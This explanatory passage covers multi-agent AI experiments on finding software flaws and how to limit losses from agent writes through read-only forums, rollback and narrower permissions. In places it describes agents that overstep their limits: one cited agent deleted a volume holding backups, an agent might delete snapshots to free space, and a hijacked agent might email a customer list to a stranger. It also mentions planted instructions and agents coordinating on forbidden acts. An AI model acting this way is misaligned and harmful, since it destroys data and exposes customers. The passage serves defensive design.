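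With the model Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or about one flaw per 102,000 tokens. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about one per 310,000.

However, the groups also differed in where they could search. The independent agents were told to focus on each project's core code, while the agents with the forum could search anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside the core. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two groups found a similar number per token, so the agents with the forum may have had easier places to look.

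Sharing may still have helped, because the agents with the forum built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company that wants to find as many as possible should probably use both methods. To measure the value of the forum itself, Anthropic would need a third group that could search anywhere but had no forum.

Even if the forum was valuable, the agents did not need unrestricted write access. They needed to post findings and reviews, but not to edit or delete each other's posts. A forum that only allows new posts would keep most of the benefit and leave a record of who wrote what. It could still contain a planted instruction or help agents coordinate on something forbidden, so somebody would have to monitor it.

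Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that much of the benefit of sharing comes from reading. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and each agent had some facts that the others lacked. Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For decisions like these, a company would do better to let one agent read everything than to have several agents write to one another about what they know.

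### When reversal can replace prevention

The earlier bound on losses can include an undo. Let u be the chance that the undo works, r the cost of carrying it out, and B the damage if it fails. With N tasks a month and a chance p of a harmful write in each:

expected loss per month ≤ N × p × [(1 − u) × B + u × r]

In the earlier example, the agent made 0.2 harmful writes a month and could destroy $500,000 worth of data, which gave a bound of $100,000 a month. If the company adds a rollback that works 95% of the time and costs $1,000 to carry out, the bound falls to $5,190 a month. The narrower token reduced it further, to $400 a month, and a failed rollback could still cost $500,000 at once. If the agent does not need the broad token, removing it is better than relying on rollback.

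Undoing writes is most useful for permissions that the agent needs, and it works best against mistakes and clashes. Somebody has to notice the bad write before the saved copies expire and before too many people or agents rely on it. People usually notice a deleted database within minutes, but they may miss a slightly wrong price for months. The saved copies also have to be somewhere the agent cannot write, unlike the backups PocketOS kept on the volume that its agent deleted.

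An attacker can choose actions for which u is close to zero. If a hijacked agent can either change a versioned table or email the customer list to a stranger, the attacker will probably choose the email, which a rollback can't undo. An agent trying to finish its task may also delete the snapshots to free up space, if its permissions allow it.

The shop's owner could therefore let the deployment agent release software on its own as long as the previous version is ready to restore and the release does not alter customers' data or contact anyone outside. Refunds could wait an hour in an outbox while software checks for duplicates, a slight delay for customers that would catch some errors before the money leaves. The owner should still prevent the agents from deleting backups, sending the customer list outside the company or paying unapproved accounts, because no rollback would reliably repair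 the damage.
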